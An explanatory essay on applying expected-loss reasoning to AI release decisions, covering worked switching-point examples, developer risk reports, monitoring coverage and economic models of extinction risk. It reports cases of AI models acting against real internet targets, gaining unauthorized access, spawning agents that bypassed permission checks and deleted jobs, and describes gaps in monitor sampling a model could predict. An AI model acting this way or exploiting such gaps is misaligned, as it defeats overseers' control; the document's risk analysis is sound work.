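# When expected value reasoning breaks down for AI deployment decisions with tail risks

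## The release decision and the expected-loss calculation

Expected value reasoning is the standard method for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and takes the action with the largest sum. Insurers use this method to price policies, and governments use it to judge safety rules. Companies that build advanced AI models, and the officials who oversee them, could also use it to decide whether a model should be released. A new model may bring large benefits to millions of users but also carry a small chance of catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. The method gives a clear answer when people roughly agree on how likely and how large the harm is, but with AI releases they often disagree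 about both.

### Who decides, and between what

Most of the decision lies with the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Under a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards, and does not deploy a model if this residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. This test leaves out the model's benefits, so it covers only half of an expected value calculation.

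Few developers quantify risk even that far. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards. But the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests several formats for risk estimates, including a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros, which are the inputs to the calculation below.

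The government has a smaller formal role in the United States than in Europe. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

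But officials can do more than the word "voluntary" suggests. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June, days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals.

The options fall into three groups. The first is general release, in which anyone can use the model, usually with some safeguards. Dangerous abilities do not by themselves rule out a release. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it planned a release with stronger safeguards.

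Under restricted release, the developer chooses who gets access or widens access in stages. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic brought back Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Withholding a model means not releasing it to the public, at least for now. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reported a decision not to release it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay and reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. A company may still use a withheld model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment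 as a separate stage, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that such use can carry significant risks that few outsiders examine.

### Expected loss and expected utility

Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Someone with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $10 plus $50, or $60. Most of it comes from the less likely loss, as can happen when deploying an AI system carries a small chance of very large harm.

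Expected utility is the same sum, with outcomes measured by how good or bad they are instead of in money. A $1,000 loss can matter more to someone who lives on $10,000 a year than to someone who lives on $100,000, because it takes a tenth of the first person's income and a hundredth of the second's. The two sums usually rank options the same way when the stakes are small compared with what people own, but they may rank them differently when the stakes are catastrophic.

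One argument for deciding this way appeals to coherence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose preferences satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that preferences do not run in a circle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. The other conditions are more open to doubt. Continuity, for example, implies that some chance of catastrophe is small enough to be worth taking for a modest gain, and a person who thinks certain outcomes must never be gambled with will refuse to take that chance. The theorem also doesn't specify which utilities to use, so a regulator who gives a catastrophe an enormous negative value is as coherent as one who values it at the market rate.

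Another argument for using expected value rests on long-run averages. An insurer with a million policies will pay out close to the expected loss per policy, because good and bad luck nearly cancel. This argument is strong for many small, independent decisions but much weaker for a single release with a huge possible loss, because there may be no long run in which luck evens out.

American agencies have weighed the costs and benefits of major rules for more than forty years. This method puts different hazards on one scale. An agency that doesn't multiply each harm by its probability can easily spend $100 million to prevent one death when the same money would have prevented ten elsewhere. The method also requires officials to write down their numbers, which lets critics challenge them. These are good reasons to start with expected value, and anyone who proposes to abandon it should be able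 to say which of them doesn't apply in their case.

Analysts compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not on the worth of any particular person's life. In the United States it is about $10 million per life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists infer the figure largely from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs, so multiplying it by a million deaths extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

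A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average, or to make it infinite. Human height has no such tail, so adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand hardly changes the average. But a few pandemics account for most pandemic deaths, so an average taken over some quiet decades would be far too low. Harm from AI may well be distributed more like pandemic deaths than like height. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This definition has no upper limit, so it covers both an incident with 51 deaths and one with a million, which is nearly twenty thousand times as large.

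Ambiguity means not knowing which probabilities are right. A gambler knows the odds for a fair die but not for one that a stranger has weighted. For some AI risks, not knowing the odds is normal. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, meaning a system that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. Developers admit similar uncertainty about new models. O'Brien reported that when OpenAI restricted Sol, the company said the model did not cross its own risk threshold but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. OpenAI gave this uncertainty as one reason for the phased release.

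### The release example

Suppose a laboratory has finished a new model and must decide whether to release it generally, restrict its release, or withhold it for the coming year. In this invented example, general release brings $40 billion of benefit over the year, restricted release brings $25 billion, and withholding brings nothing. The only possible catastrophe kills a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million per life.

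Let p be the probability of the catastrophe during the year under general release. Under restricted release the probability is one fifth of p, since fewer people can reach the model and the laboratory can vet them. If the laboratory withholds the model the probability is zero, which sets aside theft and internal use. The expected net benefit of each option, in billions of dollars, is then:

- general release: 40 − 10,000p
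- restricted release: 25 − 2,000p
- withholding: 0

Take p = 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. The expected loss is $1 billion under general release and $0.2 billion under restricted release, which leaves 39, 24.8 and 0. General release wins easily. Higher values of p change the answer:

| p | General release ($bn) | Restricted release ($bn) | Withholding ($bn) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 39 | 24.8 | 0 | General |
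| 0.1% | 30 | 23 | 0 | General |
| 0.5% | −10 | 15 | 0 | Restricted |
| 1% | −60 | 5 | 0 | Restricted |
| 2% | −160 | −15 | 0 | Withholding |

Setting the options equal in pairs gives the values of p at which the best choice changes. General and restricted release are equal when 40 − 10,000p = 25 − 2,000p, so p = 0.1875%. Restricted release and withholding are equal when 25 − 2,000p = 0, so p = 1.25%. General release is therefore best when p is below about 0.19%, restricted release from there to 1.25%, and withholding above that.

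Each switching point is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it averts. Restricting the model gives up $15 billion of benefit and removes four fifths of the chance of a $10 trillion loss, so the first switching point is $15 billion divided by $8 trillion, or about 0.19%. Withholding the model instead of restricting it gives up another $25 billion and removes the remaining fifth, so the second is $25 billion divided by $2 trillion, or 1.25%. Forecasters use the same ratio to work out when a storm warning is worth acting on.

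Without the option of restricted release, the laboratory would release the model to everyone if p were below 0.4% and withhold it if p were above 0.4%. At 0.3%, it would choose general release, worth $10 billion, even though restricted release is worth $19 billion. At 0.5%, it would withhold the model and forgo the $15 billion that restricted release is worth.

Some readers will find these answers too permissive. At p = 1%, the calculation favors restricted release even though it carries a one in 500 chance of a million deaths within the year. It counts the 2,000 expected deaths as a $20 billion loss, against $25 billion of benefit. Someone who objects to that trade may reject the dollar value placed on a life, or may reject treating a small chance of a million deaths as equal to 2,000 certain ones. The net benefit of $5 billion does not separate these two objections.

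At p = 0.01%, the expected gain of $39 billion per release is a long-run figure. Ten thousand such releases would cause one catastrophe on average. But a laboratory makes only a handful of major releases a year, and each one either gains the world $40 billion or loses it $9,960 billion.

### Where the calculation can fail

An expected-loss calculation can mislead because of its inputs, even when the arithmetic is correct. The size of the loss may have no stable average, people may dispute the probability, or the decision-maker may count the wrong losses.

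The $10 trillion figure represents a range of possible catastrophes. If one in a hundred of them killed a hundred million people instead of a million, the average loss would roughly double, to $19.9 trillion, and both switching points would fall by about half. That rare case would contribute about as much to the average as all the others combined, yet it is the one with the least evidence. With a heavy enough tail, each rarer and larger case adds a similar amount, and the average never converges. Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, under which expected utility can put an unlimited value on insurance against catastrophe, is the extreme version of this problem.

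Disagreement about p can be just as damaging, because restricted release has the lowest expected loss only within a narrow range of p, whose upper end is less than seven times its lower end. An expert who estimates p at 0.15% can therefore recommend general release while another who estimates it at 1.5% recommends withholding the same model. A tenfold difference is not a large disagreement about an event that has never happened. The decision-maker can average the two estimates or use a decision rule that doesn't require a single value of p, but the expected-loss formula can't be used to choose between these options.

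The sum may also include losses that would occur without the release. It should count only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other developers' models would cause anyway. O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risks that other publicly available models didn't also pose. If he is right, keeping the model offline prevented very little harm. In the release example, p = 0.5% calls for restricted release. If four fifths of that probability would exist regardless of what the laboratory did, its own release adds only 0.1 percentage points, and general release is the best option.

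Errors in the other direction are at least as easy to make, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A laboratory that captures the whole benefit of its model but can lose at most $1 trillion of the $10 trillion would, if it counted only its own gains and losses, set its switching points ten times too high, at about 1.9% and 12.5%. At p = 1%, it would choose general release, with 10,000 expected deaths.

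## Estimating how likely and how large the harm is

The release example assumed a value for p, the chance of a catastrophe during the year. A real laboratory has to estimate p without any past cases to count. Analysts therefore break the catastrophe into smaller events they know at least something about, and estimate the chances of those instead.

### From scenarios to a number

The analyst first chooses scenarios, meaning specific ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and splits each one into a chain of events that must all happen. The analyst estimates how likely each event would be without the model, which is the baseline, and then uses tests, historical records or expert judgment to estimate how much the model changes that probability. Multiplying the resulting probabilities gives the probability of the scenario, as long as each one assumes that the earlier events in the chain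 have happened. Adding up the probabilities of the scenarios gives p.

Suppose the laboratory in the release example considers two scenarios. In the first, people use the model to help them make a biological weapon. The numbers are invented:

| Link | Without the model | With general release |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chance that an attempt produces a working weapon | 1% | 2% |
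| Chance that a working weapon kills a million people | 10% | 10% |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

For numbers this small, the expected number of catastrophes is almost the same as the probability of at least one, so this scenario adds 0.3 percentage points to p.

In the second scenario, the model causes the harm on its own. The laboratory estimates a 2% chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw in its goals, a 50% chance that a flawed model attempts something catastrophic within the year, a 20% chance that the safeguards miss the attempt, and a 50% chance that a missed attempt kills a million people. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of a million deaths. The baseline is zero, because an unreleased model can't act in the world (the example sets internal use aside).

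Together the scenarios give p = 0.4%. The expected loss under general release is then $40 billion, which cancels the whole benefit, while restricted release is worth $17 billion.

A baseline without any AI shows how much risk AI adds in total. To find the marginal risk, the analyst has to include other developers' models in the baseline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covers both marginal risk and what the company calls absolute risk, the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices.

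Measured baselines go out of date quickly. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) cites a 2024 exercise by the research institute RAND, in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to what they could do. This result is useful evidence about the models of the time, but almost no evidence about models released two years later.

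Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment, and they developed much of it for nuclear reactors. They estimate how often a coolant pipe breaks, how often the backup pumps then fail to start, and how often the containment building then leaks. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), cited by Ziosi and colleagues, adapted nuclear and aerospace practice to identify and analyze AI risks. In their framework, assessors assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice.

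The structure of nuclear risk assessment carries over to AI better than its data do. The nuclear industry runs thousands of similar pumps and records their failures. Nobody has a comparable record of how often testing misses a flaw in a new model, and such a record would be less useful because next year's model will have a different design.

So most of the numbers come from experts. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to tie expert judgments to test results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each splitting an attack into the stages that security professionals commonly use. They estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

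Some of the estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts give figures privately, see a summary of one another's answers, and revise their own. Others came from language models playing the part of experts. Both groups based their estimates about real attacks on a model's scores on tests of hacking skill. The team then drew a random value for each input from its estimated range, calculated the resulting loss, and repeated this many times to get a spread of possible losses. They found that AI helped attackers overall, though in different ways in different models.

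The weak step is the conversion from test scores to real attacks. A model that solves 60% of the exercises in a hacking contest won't succeed in 60% of real break-ins, and experts have few cases that show how the two rates are related. But a critic who thinks one of the conversions is wrong can change it and see how the total changes, which is impossible with a purely verbal assessment.

Estimates of the size of the harm are at least as rough. The research group MIT FutureTech gave experts in a Delphi study a severity scale whose top band covers more than a million deaths, or economic losses from $100 billion to over $10 trillion. Two experts can both choose this band and still disagree about the loss by a factor of a hundred. In the release example, general release is the best option for any p below 0.1875% if the loss is $10 trillion, but for any p below 18.75% if the loss is $100 billion.

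### Anthropic's formula for misalignment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses words where SaferAI uses numbers. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 contains a formula for the expected harm from misalignment. Misalignment here means model behavior that a reasonable and fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles for the model. Behavior includes hidden reasoning that could affect an output. Honest mistakes do not count as misalignment.

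For each form of misalignment, the formula multiplies three factors:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic applies this to misalignment it has reason to think exists, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in narrow circumstances testers could plausibly miss. It then adds the risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose and from routes to catastrophe that are not on its list. The list has eight routes, which broadly involve a model undermining safety research, compromising later models, escaping the company's control, or interfering with other developers and governments.

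Anthropic's ratings for the main terms are as follows:

| Form of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, broad | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, narrow | Low (one rating for probability and harm combined) | | Likely |

Anthropic also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and argues that its list of routes is sufficient.

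Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it helps only someone who can measure the factors. Ratings such as "low" make this hard because they can't be multiplied. The product of two "low" factors is one in a hundred if "low" means one in ten, but one in a million if it means one in a thousand. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and would be inclined to choose "medium".

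American intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when they reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In the release example, two people could easily agree that the risk is "low" while one means 0.1%, which favors general release, and the other means 2%, which favors withholding.

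Anthropic has a reason to avoid numbers, since a figure such as 0.3% would look far more precise than the evidence allows, and readers might quote it without its uncertainty. But a range would avoid this problem and still let someone multiply the probability by the size of the harm.

The February report shows how one estimate can depend on another. Anthropic focused on sabotage by AI that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, and reasoned that the expected harm from the sabotage would then be about half that of the catastrophe itself. For a $10 trillion catastrophe that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening, the sabotage adds half a percentage point, or $50 billion in expected loss. If the chance is otherwise 0.1%, the sabotage adds only $5 billion. Any dispute about the likelihood of the catastrophe therefore carries over in full to the estimate for sabotage.

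### Why the rating rose

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" in February. In August it rated the corresponding risk, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

The main incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models between July 25 and 28, and in ten of the runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 distinct actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the usual safeguards.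 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after an error in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, which is useful evidence that this kind of behavior occurs but weaker evidence about the other two factors in the formula. The challenge called for hacking, the safeguards were off, and none of the actions came close to a catastrophe.

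Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's tests, and it did not put the 8% or any other new figure into its formula. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is a sensible response to a surprise, but the rating no longer comes from the formula. It now partly reflects the chance that the argument itself is wrong, which Anthropic did not quantify.

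Mowshowitz also found a mistake in how the risks were added up. Anthropic rates deliberately engineered misalignment as a "low" risk, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the formula never supported a total of "very low" if the words mean the same thing throughout.

### METR's review of the research estimate

The February report also covered the risk of AI automating research and development. Very fast automated research could upset the balance of power between countries, or allow an AI system with dangerous goals to do great harm. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, to be very low.

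METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the results showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

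METR also had a more basic objection. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could substantially speed up AI research before that point, which could contribute to the same danger. In the terms used above, Anthropic had estimated one chain and left out another that starts earlier. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written in anticipation of changes to the report, METR still found the support inadequate.

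Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model could not carry out research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, because a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but a regulator with only its report would have had no good reason to accept it.

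By August, Anthropic was also using CoBench, which measures how often a model can diagnose technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a somewhat stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench is better than asking people for their impressions, but the 85% is itself an expert judgment, and METR's objection about what happens before full automation still applies to models that score below it.

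Outside reviewers can check a risk estimate only against the information available to them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August misalignment estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers of a published review can't know how many reviews a developer would have blocked.

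### Scenarios that nobody has written down

A sum over scenarios leaves out any scenario the analyst didn't think of, so if the other terms are right, the result is a minimum. Much therefore depends on Anthropic's claim that its list of eight routes is sufficient, which Mowshowitz rejects. Preparing for eight named dangers shows little about how a developer would handle a ninth. A record of dealing well with dangers it had not prepared for would be more convincing.

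A list of scenarios is probably too short if events outside it keep changing the estimate. In the August report, for example, offensive hacking was not one of the main risk categories and had no chapter or rating, but hacking incidents led Anthropic to raise the misalignment rating.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to identify more of the possible harms. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to know how often it will happen. With advanced AI, analysts can't name all the harms whose probabilities they want to estimate.

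Their model for the process is a request that the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sent to insurers. It described a car bomb with radioactive material at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with a stated wind direction. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, even though no such attack has happened.

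Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, repeatedly. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. It sends the story to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who normally price risks, to estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with those for past catastrophes, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts on the next story. The expected loss per year, excluding gradual, everyday risks, is the sum of frequency times average loss over all the catastrophes observed or imagined so far.

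A hypothetical example in the paper shows what an analyst loses by not speculating. A scenario that happens once in a thousand years and costs $10 trillion adds $10 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst without scenario writers might have a one in five chance of thinking of it anyway, and so would on average count $2 billion of that and miss $8 billion. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and it helps less if ordinary analysts get better at imagining disasters on their own.

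Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters is important to the proposal because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is poorly placed to judge how likely it is. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Independent underwriters can also reduce exaggerated fears by assigning low probabilities to frightening but far-fetched stories.

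It is less clear that underwriters would be good at estimating the probability of an attack. The Atlanta exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses, since it did not ask insurers how likely the bomb was. An attack at that exact corner and minute has practically zero probability, so underwriters would have to price a class of similar attacks, and two underwriters might define that class very differently. Insurers also learn from claims, and here there would be none.

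Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the loss estimates, but in their basic treatment they assume that the errors average out to zero. The errors won't average out if the whole profession is too relaxed about AI or too afraid of it. They do consider that overly fearful estimates could lead a regulator to block a technology. They also warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the ones they haven't imagined.

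### Multiplied guesses and shared causes

When estimates are multiplied, their errors multiply too. In the release example, the scenario in which the model acts on its own has four links. If each link's true probability is double the laboratory's guess, the scenario's probability is 1.6% instead of 0.1%. This raises p to 1.9%, which means the laboratory should withhold the model. If each true probability is half the guess, p is 0.31% and restricted release remains best. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so if each guess is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be off by a factor of about four. An analyst can find which guess adds the most uncertainty by recalculating p with each link in turn at the top and bottom of its plausible range.

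A less obvious mistake is to use a "middle" value for each link in the chain. Someone who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% may write down 1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one. But expected loss depends on the average, which is 5.05%. An estimate that multiplies several such middle values can look careful and still be many times too low.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links can also mislead when one cause affects several of them. The cybersecurity post on the August report describes a clear case. For eleven months, until April 2026, about 50,000 people who worked for outside vendors and gave feedback on Claude's answers used models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Suppose that a filter and its backup each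 fail 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, they happen together once in ten thousand times. If a single setting disables both, they happen together whenever someone gets the setting wrong, which could be once in a hundred times.

Anthropic's misalignment estimate depends heavily on a shared cause of this kind. The first claim in its argument is that its models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without leaving evidence. This claim supports both a low probability of hidden misalignment, because tests would have found it, and the conclusion that safeguards would limit the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

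The same thing can happen in the release example. The laboratory assumed that its safeguards would miss 20% of catastrophic attempts. But a flawed model may have passed testing because it is good at hiding, in which case the safeguards might miss 80% of its attempts. At that rate, the scenario's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, and p rises to 0.7%.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Much of the case that harm is unlikely rests on a developer having looked for problems and found none. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes such an argument about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, arguing that its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued bad goals.

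This can be a good argument, but its strength depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem if there was one. Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the tests catch 90% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they catch 50%, it falls only to 2.6%, and if they catch 10%, to 4.5%. The relevant detection rate is the one for dangerous models. Mowshowitz argues that a model's ability to recognize tests undermines them much more when the model is dangerous, since such a model has the most to hide.

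Rare failures are hard to rule out even when the model isn't hiding anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that current methods search for inputs that make a model behave catastrophically, but there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. After n independent and representative trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by n. A laboratory that expects a billion uses a year would therefore need about three billion trials without a failure to show that fewer than one in a billion uses will go badly wrong.

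Monitoring has the same limits. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause great harm, and that its monitors would probably catch at least one of them. But one monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions taken through the most common coding tools and only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. According to the cybersecurity post, the incidents behind the higher rating occurred in that less-monitored traffic. The monitor has a 94% chance of sampling at least one of ten attempts at the 25% rate, but only an 18% chance of sampling at least one of a hundred at the 0.2% rate, where reaching 95% would take about 1,500 attempts. It also has to recognize a sampled attempt as harmful. These figures assume that the attempts are spread at random, but Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps.

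In the vendor case, the lack of recorded warnings while the filters were off was not evidence against misuse, because the recording was off too. Anthropic later ran an automated check on the transcripts it had kept, out of about 133 million exchanges. Excluding authorized testing, the check flagged 62 conversations, and none showed worrying misuse. This is evidence against such misuse, but its strength depends on what the check would have missed.

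In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's monitoring. The agent started further agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the damage. It believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

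## Weighing the harm against the benefits

Once the laboratory has estimated p, it has to weigh the expected harm against the benefits. Economists have published this calculation for AI as a whole, where the benefits could include decades of fast growth and the harm could include human extinction. At that scale, the answer depends heavily on how people value extra income, longer lives and future generations.

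### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, people choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person by about 10% and carries a fixed chance, δ, of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−δT). Survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

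Another year of AI is worth its risk, δ, as long as the growth rate, g, is larger than δ × v, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. People should therefore stop using AI when v reaches g/δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual policy figures, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if their relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), and a quarter as much if it is 2.

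Suppose δ is 1% a year. Then g/δ is 10, and people should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, so people should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

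If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, even under logarithmic utility. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up". No existing evidence could settle whether the risk is 1% or 2% a year, yet under logarithmic utility that difference changes how long people should run the AI from forty years to zero.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI, and it allows AI to lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting:

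| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds little once risk aversion is well above 1. With a risk aversion of 2, if death is valued at 0 and an average American life today at 6, a life of infinite consumption is valued at only 7. Moving from 6 to 7 justifies at most a one in seven chance of death. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the maximum justified risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

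Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so it implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason not to use logarithmic utility for gambles of this size.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher consumption does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and at a risk aversion of 2 it raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. For people who already live well, more consumption adds little compared with another century of life. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are in the same units, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

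This is probably the best argument for accepting a large risk, but it depends on the halved death rate, which Jones assumes rather than estimates. The model also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could have the same medicine ten years later at a much lower risk, the gain from adopting now would be ten extra years of that medicine, which would justify only a much smaller risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered.

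People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the gamble, because they have different amounts to gain. In the simpler model with a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a risk of up to 4% a year, while someone with twice the average should accept only 0.8%. Most of the world's population is on the poorer side of this comparison, unlike most of the people who make release decisions.

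### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mainly by cutting back their economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile. The comparison shows how much a rich country has been willing to give up, but Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

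The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But the $100,000 buys protection for all of someone's remaining years, so the cost should be spread over time. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years, this comes to about 5–10% of income a year.

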